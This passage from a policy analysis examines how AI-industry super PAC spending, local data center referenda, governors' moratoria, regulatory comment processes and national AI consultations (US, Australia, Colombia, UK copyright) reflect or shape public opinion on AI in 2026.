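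This one race also distorts the national totals. In White's count, $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Because the race was a Democratic primary, money spent on either side counts as helping a Democrat. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan does. Without that spending, the AI groups' money was split almost evenly between the parties.

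After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and quotes a campaign finance researcher who thinks the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center boom. But primaries also have fewer voters, so the same sum has more effect there, and the groups may have planned to spend early anyway.

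Much of the advertising had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026) investigated more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." If these candidates win, we can't infer from their victories what their voters want from AI policy. Leading the Future probably chose its candidates for their views on AI, and then its affiliates used whatever messages would get them elected.

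### Do wins show influence?

The table shows competitive general election races that had been called by the morning after the election and in which AI groups had spent at least $250,000 during the year. The figures come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI groups' main spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
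| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Evans lost to Rutinel |
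| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, while You Can Push Back and the Guardrails Alliance favor more regulation. Stan puts the South Carolina spending at $4.8 million. All but one of the Republicans lost, whether their supporters wanted more AI regulation or less. The national swing to the Democrats explains these losses better than anyone's position on AI. South Carolina may be a partial exception, because Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads about "Data Center Darline."

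A super PAC's high win rate is also poor evidence of its influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI groups, told reporters that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

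Even if Fairshake's money had no effect, its 74 favorites would still have won, and its candidates would have won about 9 of the 18 competitive races if those were coin flips. That would be 83 wins out of 92, or 90 percent. White counted 84 actual wins, so the record is almost no evidence of whether the money worked. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future followed a similar pattern in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. By White's count, safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests that crypto and AI groups spent money on, but only 18 percent of the dollars. White thinks the groups use such spending to reward loyal politicians and improve their win rates. The primaries show the same gap between races and dollars. Crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but 28 percent of their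 dollars were on the losing side, according to White's *Election results*.

A candidate's loss doesn't prove that money has no influence, either. Graham might have lost by more without it. A super PAC can also influence lawmakers it spends nothing on, if they see what happened to someone like Bores and decide not to sponsor an AI bill. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), groups with ties to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

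This kind of influence depends on lawmakers' fear, which can fade. Fairshake took credit in 2024 for unseating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of the crypto industry. Crypto groups spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning, and he won anyway. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. The AI groups have had no comparable early success. To measure this influence, researchers would need to find out which AI bills lawmakers considered and then dropped, and they can't learn that from election results.

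### What donations buy

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a match between donations and votes doesn't show that the money changed the votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who lived in the district. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organization told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

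The experiment measured only access to members of Congress, who can meet a donor and then vote the other way. The donors were also local supporters of one organization, not billionaires, and gifts to candidates are legally different from super PAC spending. Access may still matter a great deal for AI, because anyone who gets a meeting can explain the technology to the official, and half of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about it.

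AI executives have had plenty of access to the Trump administration. Franzen reports that Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and attended its dinner with the president in October 2026. This doesn't show that the gift bought a policy, because Trump has treated AI's growth as a national priority for nearly two years, which would attract such donors anyway.

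### Six AI measures and what the public wanted

Comparing individual measures with public opinion shows more about who influences AI policy than election results do. The table lists six measures alongside the closest polling. Except for the polls on California's first bill, these are national surveys about AI regulation in general, so they are only a rough guide to what people thought of a particular measure.

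| Measure | Opinion at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Sponsored polls gave opposite results | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | 41% feared federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% that it would go too far | House passed it, Senate removed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The same survey | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 8 in 10 preferred careful development to speed (Fox News) | Became law with weaker terms |
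| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | 68% said government had done too little (Annenberg) | Became law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 64% said government needs to regulate AI (Rasmussen Reports) | Companies made voluntary commitments |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, and the legislature then removed a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

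The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, published polls showing that Californians supported the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll showing that they didn't, but it had first told respondents about fines and state bureaucrats. Governor Gavin Newsom could have cited polls to support either signing or vetoing the bill. He vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

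A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It was narrower than the vetoed bill, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing it. Anthropic endorsed it. The bill also drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto, so companies weren't the only elites with influence over the text. Because both bills regulated the same companies, public support for regulation can't explain why one failed and the other passed, but the bills differed in their content and in the opposition they faced.

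New York's RAISE Act was weakened after the legislature passed it. The legislature's version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Voters who wanted "more regulation" got it, and few would have known what had been removed. This is roughly what Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts, though Hochul may simply have preferred the milder version.

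Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California lawmakers had given up on audits only the year before. Illinois's governor signed the bill a month after Bores's defeat, so the millions that Leading the Future spent in New York had evidently not deterred every state politician.

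Congress could have overridden all of these laws. In 2025 Republicans put a 10-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The White House then tried and failed to add the ban to a defense bill, and afterward ordered the Justice Department to take action against states with their own AI laws. This account comes from Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who opposed the ban, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

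The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter there, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban, and they had an obvious interest in keeping their states' powers. The public's wishes were less clear, since Annenberg later found much more support for federal than for state leadership on AI. State politicians' opposition and Congress's usual bias toward the status quo probably stopped preemption together.

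The White House accord of September 29, 2026 fits public opinion least well. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord relies on the companies' own commitments and creates no regulator, though it leaves room for later legislation. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord, according to a Semafor report that Franzen cites. About a week before the signing, Rasmussen finished the poll in which 64 percent of likely voters said the government needs to regulate AI and 26 percent wanted it to stay out of the way.

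Public opinion may still have had some effect. The administration faced a difficult election and had reason to show that it was doing something about AI, and companies had reason to offer a mild agreement before Congress wrote a stricter law. If so, voters helped bring about the agreement, although one of the companies it was meant to restrain helped write it.

Democrats now have enough votes to try to pass a law. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026, and Trahan is now revising it. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer fails to control catastrophic risks. Trahan writes that the midterms showed voters want such rules. The exit polls were mostly about data centers, so they are weak evidence that voters want a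 bill about catastrophic risk, although other polls suggest people would support it. Trump can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

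## Local votes and opposition to data centers

A company needs local permission to build a data center, but not to release an AI model. A data center requires land, a great deal of electricity and often water. Developers may have to ask a council to rezone farmland, negotiate tax breaks, apply for a grid connection and get environmental permits from the state. Officials can refuse at any of these steps, and in some American towns residents can petition for a public vote on the council's decision.

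Organized business loses some of its usual advantage in local disputes over data centers, because the neighbors of a proposed site also have a lot to lose and can organize easily. Petitions also need fewer signatures in small places. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, opponents needed only about 1,000 to get a measure onto the April 2026 ballot, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). A proposed statewide ban on large data centers in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures and missed the July deadline, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). However, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban in an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

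### The votes of November 3, 2026

On November 3, American voters sided with limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local contests on the issue, according to Ballotpedia, a website that tracks US elections (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers, including 17 full or partial bans, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 percent of voters told the city council not to approve AI data centers (Miller, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, 2026).

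In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71 percent of voters opposed allowing data centers on about 14,000 acres of city-owned land. Registered Republicans outnumber Democrats there by more than two to one. But the city did not control the federal land inside its limits, where a federal agency had approved a different data center in June. The city had to appeal to a federal board, which threw out the approval in October (Heath, 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*).

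In February, the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. About 80 percent of voters later chose to undo all four rezonings (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). In Janesville, Wisconsin, 62.82 percent of voters approved a measure that requires a public vote on any plan worth more than $450 million for a former General Motors site (Schulz, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, 2026).

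The Wilmington and Janesville projects had both collapsed before Election Day. The developer of a planned data center in Monterey Park, California, withdrew in March, three months before voters there banned data centers, according to the magazine Governing. The votes in these towns made it harder for another developer to propose a data center.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot text didn't mention data centers, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood wants one. Lundry, who counted 47 measures in a separate tracker, found that support for restrictions varied with the type of question.

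| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but care less about procedure. Different towns voted on different measures, though, so differences between the towns may explain some of the variation in the results.

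Most of the measures also began as citizen petitions, so they were held where opponents were already organized. The results should therefore overstate opposition, but apparently not by much. Across all 47 measures, 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes favored restrictions, close to the 76 percent of voters in two national exit polls who opposed a data center in their community.

### What people object to

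Higher electricity bills are the most common worry about data centers. In a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters that Lundry cites, 23 percent named higher bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer a result showing that people worry more about bills than about AI. But the result is consistent with a University of Houston poll, in which 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill.

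Neighbors have more immediate complaints, such as noise from cooling systems and generators. In Monterey Park, residents also feared air pollution.

Many people distrust the companies that develop data centers. In the University of Southern California's October survey, 71 percent of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers, and 59 percent said the same of the national government. Anger about the process seems to matter too. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the facilities.

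Focus groups suggest that some of the hostility has little to do with measurable local effects. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard participants call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and that some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Explaining that data centers also run GPS navigation and Netflix did little good, because participants replied that those services already worked fine.

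### Why a vote on a building is not a vote on AI

A yes-or-no ballot doesn't show which of these motives a voter had. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day but dreads the noise of cooling fans votes no, and so does someone who wants to stop AI altogether. Someone else may fear AI and still vote for a data center because the town needs the tax revenue.

Voters also oppose data centers much more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. If the local votes were mainly about AI, location should matter much less.

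People also fought data centers before most of them had an opinion about AI. In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde, a small Dutch town, approved a huge data center for Meta. A local party that opposed it came first in the March 2022 council elections, and Meta dropped the plan that summer, months before ChatGPT's release. The Dutch parliament had also objected to the project, so the local election wasn't the only pressure on Meta.

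Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI affects how Americans see data centers, although he warned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational. This is plausible, given what the focus groups said, but vote totals can't show how much that anxiety matters. A survey that asked the same residents about a nearby data center and about rules for AI models would help measure its effect.

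The votes are also weak evidence of which politicians people want. In Boulder City, a mayor who had been open to a data center won re-election with about 77 percent of the vote, and a council candidate who had campaigned mainly against data centers finished third in a race for two seats. Elsewhere, disputes over data centers may have hurt local officials politically. Box Elder County, Utah, got two new commissioners after one such dispute (Marchant, *After data center controversy*, 2026), and opponents in some places have tried to recall officials.

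### How governors responded

New York was the first state to pause new large data centers. The legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The July 14 order paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers for up to a year. The state would use the time to write rules so that residents don't pay for the new power lines, and Hochul also promised to seek the repeal of sales tax exemptions for massive data centers (Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) estimates that the order halted $10 billion of development.

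Texas followed less than three weeks later. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted approvals until regulators had audited every data center seeking to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). In September, he extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as one of several escalating steps before the November election.

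The timing suggests Abbott was trying to get ahead of voters, but the order was less drastic than it sounded. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, while many other projects were exempt (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that industry leaders praised the audits and policy watchers doubted they would slow growth much. As with New York's RAISE Act, the announcement may have pleased voters while the details suited industry. Abbott may also have had real worries about the grid.

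Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a complete pause on data centers. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) cites an estimate by the energy data site Cleanview that the pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centers, depending on how Hinojosa carries it out. Many of those projects might never have been built anyway.

By early September at least fifteen other states had moratorium bills, but few were likely to pass soon (Heatmap News, *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause*, 2026). New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, backed a pause after residents of the small town of Bow learned that a developer might want its former coal plant. New Hampshire has almost no data centers, so Ayotte risked little by taking the popular side. A pause in Texas would be much stronger evidence that politicians follow public opinion.

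States can also change electricity tariffs, the rules that set what each type of customer pays. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and substations for a data center that never opens. If it spreads the cost over 500,000 customers, each pays $600. In 2025 Ohio regulators tried to prevent this by making large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. The rule addresses the objection that voters raise most often, but AEP Ohio had asked for it to protect itself and its customers, so public anger was not the only reason for it.

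### How much has opposition stopped?

Estimates of data center cancellations differ a good deal. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) cites figures from the climate company Relae showing that community opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the halted investment that quarter at $64 billion. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion for the same quarter and at least $260 billion for the first nine months of the year. The research group Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but that includes delays as well as cancellations (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

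Heatmap's researchers track public officials, regulatory filings and local media. They think their total for canceled investment is too low, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. But the total may also overstate the effect of opposition, because it counts investments canceled after sustained local opposition, whether or not the opposition was the cause. A developer may cancel because it can't get enough power or money, even if it could have overcome the opposition. About half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. To know how many of those cancellations the backlash caused, we'd need the cancellation rate for similar projects that faced no opposition.

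Many proposals are also speculative and may be dropped without any local protest. After Ohio's new tariff made it costly to reserve power, AEP Ohio's list of planned data centers shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. And a company that loses one site may build at another, so a canceled project doesn't always reduce computing capacity.

Financing problems can also stem partly from public opposition. Heatmap News reports that data center stocks fell sharply after Hinojosa's victory. If investors expect more pauses and therefore charge more for financing, public opposition can stop a project even in a town where nobody has complained.

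### What companies offer the neighbors

Companies have begun to make concessions. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, to replenish more water than they use, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. Some developers propose smaller facilities to win support, as Harmol Samra of the developer Host Digital discusses in Heatmap News' *The Developer that Builds Local Support with ‘Right-sized’ Data Centers* (2026). Many bans encourage this because they apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts.

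A company's promise to cover power costs addresses the most common complaint, but people who don't trust technology companies at all have little reason to believe it. A tariff or a bond is more convincing because the company can't quietly drop it. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent of voters approved a measure that requires developers of hyperscale data centers to provide a financial guarantee if they want certain tax incentives.

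### Should a town be able to say no?

The case against local vetoes is that residents consider the noise and other local harms but ignore the benefits to people across the country who use the AI. If every town refuses, the country could end up with fewer data centers than most of its citizens would choose. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, opposes a national ban and points out that some areas want the economic development.

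Business groups often argue that local votes drive investment away. After the Janesville vote, Milwaukee's business association warned that a required referendum could make investment "move elsewhere." That would hurt Janesville, but the country would lose little if the data center were built in another town. The national loss would be large only if developers ran out of willing places, or if the remaining places were much more expensive or slower to build in.

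Defenders of the veto can reply that it forces companies to pay for the harm they do. Suppose a data center would make its owner a $50 million profit but do $10 million of damage to its neighbors. A town that can refuse the project might ask for $20 million, and both sides would still gain. By this reasoning, the veto should block only projects whose profit is smaller than the damage they do.

Bargaining doesn't always work well. A payment to the city budget may not reach the family living next to the generators, and residents may not be willing to accept money for what they'd lose. A full ban such as Monterey Park's also leaves the council nothing to negotiate, since only another public vote can overturn it. Janesville's measure leaves more room for a deal because a developer can still try to persuade voters that a particular project is worth having.

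Local vetoes also do little to protect residents from higher electricity bills. Utilities usually spread grid costs across their whole service area, so a town that bans data centers can still pay for lines that serve one in the next county, and it gets none of the tax revenue. State rules like Ohio's would do more for voters worried about their bills, but those rules are made in long utility cases that few voters follow.

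## Regulators and public consultations

The officials who set electricity tariffs or decide how a company must test medical AI usually aren't elected, so voters can't remove them for ignoring public opinion. Officials may still respond to it. The law often requires them to invite comments and consider them. Politicians who depend on voters appoint the heads of agencies, set their budgets and can take away their powers. Agencies also depend on their reputations, because a regulator that looks careless finds it harder to get funding from legislators and cooperation from companies.

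Regulators may still not follow the majority. A duty to consider public comments helps whoever writes the most useful ones. A politician may press an agency on behalf of a donor, and an agency may care more about its reputation among scientists or companies than among the public.

### How the United States makes a federal rule

Congress often passes broad laws and leaves agencies to fill in the details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, agencies usually do this through notice and comment. An agency might use this process, for example, to require employers to test AI hiring software for bias every year.

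1. The agency drafts a rule and explains its reasons and legal authority. If the rule is important enough, the White House budget office reviews the draft and can press for changes.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days. Anyone can reply.
3. Staff sort the comments and look for significant ones, which raise points that could justify changing the rule.
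4. The agency keeps, revises or drops the proposal. The budget office may review the new version.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, along with its answers to the significant comments.
6. Opponents can sue. A court can strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its powers, ignored a serious objection or changed the proposal so much that people had no fair chance to comment. Congress can also overturn it.

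Agencies respond to the evidence and arguments in public comments rather than counting them as votes. If one small company submits invoices showing that a bias test costs $40,000, the agency has to address that evidence or risk losing in court. It can use a single paragraph to answer 50,000 people who write that they don't want AI in hiring, because they have all made the same argument.

Many AI consultations have even less legal force. An agency issues a request for information before it has proposed any rule, and it generally has no duty to respond to the comments it receives.

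### Which comments change rules

Early research found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence over rules, but later studies often did. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Attention from Congress may limit this influence. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and found that congressional attention constrained interest groups' influence, but presidential attention did not.

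Companies can also lobby the White House budget office while it reviews draft regulations. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analyzed more than 1,500 regulations reviewed this way. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lobbyists may focus on rules they expect to change anyway, so some of this association may not be due to influence.

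Comments appear more influential in the largest dataset. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with agencies' responses and the text of rules. When agencies responded to a comment, they agreed with it 25 percent of the time, partly agreed 11 percent and disagreed 35 percent. Among comments matched to a modified provision, agencies adopted the wording of about 11 percent directly and took up another 12 percent in their own words. For newly added provisions, the shares were 26 and 32 percent.

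These shares exclude comments on provisions that the agency left alone, so they overstate how successful the typical comment is. Similar wording doesn't prove influence either, because the agency might have been planning the change already. Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports Love's explanation that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping control of the policy. Agencies often cite well-resourced groups whose requests they reject, so a company that gets a long reply may have had no influence.

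Ordinary commenters also tend to write about issues other than the ones agencies have to address. Spangher and colleagues classified 63 percent of industry comments as mainly economic and 67 percent of law firms' comments as mainly legal. Individuals wrote most often about the environment (35 percent) and public health (20 percent). Agencies have to weigh the costs of major rules and defend their legal authority, so comments from companies and law firms are easier for them to use. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for a version of this problem in which well-resourced groups gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material.

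Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in 40 federal dockets (official files of proposals and comments) related to AI. They analyzed 2,664 comments of at least two pages and excluded more than 10,000 shorter ones, about 80 percent of which came from individuals. Businesses submitted more of the analyzed comments than any other group, but they didn't overwhelm agencies with evidence. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

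So there is little sign that companies capture AI regulators through written comments alone. But a citation count can't measure how persuasive a comment is, and the study doesn't cover what companies tell officials in private.

### Mass and fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. The New York attorney general's office found, in *Fake Comments* (2021), that nearly 18 million of the roughly 25 million comments on the proposal were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had generated 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, mostly using real people's names without their consent. A college student had used software to submit more than 7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names.

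In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford University isolated about 800,000 comments that weren't form letters or copies and estimated that 99.7 percent of them opposed repealing the net neutrality rules. The FCC repealed the rules anyway. Its Republican majority had wanted to do so from the start, and no number of comments could legally stop it.

Agencies can group near-identical comments and answer them together, which limits the harm that fake comments do. Grouping also means that 100,000 real people who sign a form letter count for little more than one person. That is sensible if the agency wants arguments, but not if it wants to know what the public thinks.

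Large campaigns might still influence regulators through elected politicians. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* reports that lobbying coalitions do better when they mobilize more members of Congress. But members tend to side with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups run most of the mass campaigns. Groups may also choose when to campaign based on their chances of winning, which makes it hard to compare campaigns with ordinary lobbying. A coalition's breadth may also matter. Maraam Dwidar said in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of very different organizations.

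### AI consultations in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how three governments consulted the public on AI. The United States asked about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia about a draft national AI roadmap.

| Country | Comment period | Comments | Largest groups |
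|---|---|---|---|
| United States | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | 326 | Individuals 74%, companies 9% |
| Australia | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | 510 | Individuals 36%, companies 24% (of the 447 published) |
| Colombia | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | 73 | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |

None of the governments made it easy for ordinary people to take part. The American notice had 52 sub-questions, and officials promoted it mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia's call for comments didn't include the draft people were supposed to comment on, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Australia made more of an effort, holding roundtables and a virtual town hall that 345 people attended.

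Aaronson and Moreno point out that less than 1 percent of each country's population responded. The main problem, however, is that respondents volunteered, and people with strong views or a financial interest are more likely to do so. A random sample of 510 Australians would give a reasonable picture of national opinion, but even 500,000 volunteers might not. In the United States, for example, anonymous commenters strongly favored open models. This could be because most Americans favor them, or because people who build software with them heard about the consultation.

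The study concludes that none of the three governments was truly responsive. The American agency said it had listened to concerns but didn't show how comments influenced its report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analyzed the comments and added relevant contributions, but the roadmap didn't identify any resulting changes.

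The study's conclusion seems too harsh on Australia. The Australian government published a response that linked concerns from submissions to specific actions, including a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards. The government may have wanted such a group anyway, but its response is the kind of record the study found missing elsewhere.

Officials can change their minds after reading a comment and never mention it, so a missing record doesn't prove that comments had no influence. The American agency's July 2024 report recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being, which is roughly what the anonymous commenters wanted. Without earlier drafts or interviews with staff, we can't tell whether their comments affected the recommendation.

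### Britain's reversal on copyright

Britain is a clearer case of a government changing its position after a consultation. From December 2024 to February 2025, the UK government asked whether AI companies should need permission to train models on copyrighted work. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the roughly 10,100 people and organizations that used the online form.

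| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1. Require licenses in all cases | 88% |
| 2. Let AI companies use any work for data mining | 0.5% |
| 3. Let them use work unless its owner opts out | 3% |

The remaining 1.5 percent gave no preference. The government had initially said that it preferred option 3. In March 2026 it dropped that preference, and the responsible minister told Parliament, "We have listened."

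Respondents were mostly creators, rights holders and people who shared their views. More than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated, but these don't explain the lopsided result. Even if all of them came through the online form and backed option 1, about 83 percent of the other online responses would still have backed it. Who decided to respond matters more. A novelist whose books might train a chatbot had a strong reason to fill in the form, while someone who might benefit slightly from a better chatbot had almost none.

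The creative industries also had unusually good access to the public. *UK Government backs down on plan to weaken copyright* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that every national newspaper ran the slogan "Make It Fair" across its front page in a campaign led by the news industry's trade association. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed the plan. The dispute then delayed a data bill in Parliament, where the Lords and Commons sent amendments back and forth. To end the standoff, the government promised an economic assessment and a report, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*.

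The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. Creators strongly opposed option 3, the plan the government was defending, and the AI side only partly supported it. Some AI developers and researchers thought it was stricter than the rules elsewhere and wouldn't attract investment.

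Organized creators are the most likely cause of the reversal. They supplied most of the responses, ran the campaign and found allies in Parliament. The public may have agreed with them, but the consultation can't show that. The dispute was also between two sets of organized interests, so it is a poor example of the public defeating business.

Creators stopped the policy they disliked, but instead of adopting the policy they wanted, the government kept the existing law, which only 7 percent of online respondents had chosen. It said it would gather more evidence. In October 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the responsible minister that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". The same month, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked Australian plan for a similar opt-out.

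### The US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed a consultation that drew 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates. Of these, 755 came from companies, universities, nonprofits and other organizations, and most of the rest from individuals. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the organizations' requests with the plan.

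- **Common requests in the plan:** AI education and retraining, more electricity for data centers, and cooperation between government and companies.
- **Common requests missing from it:** guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.
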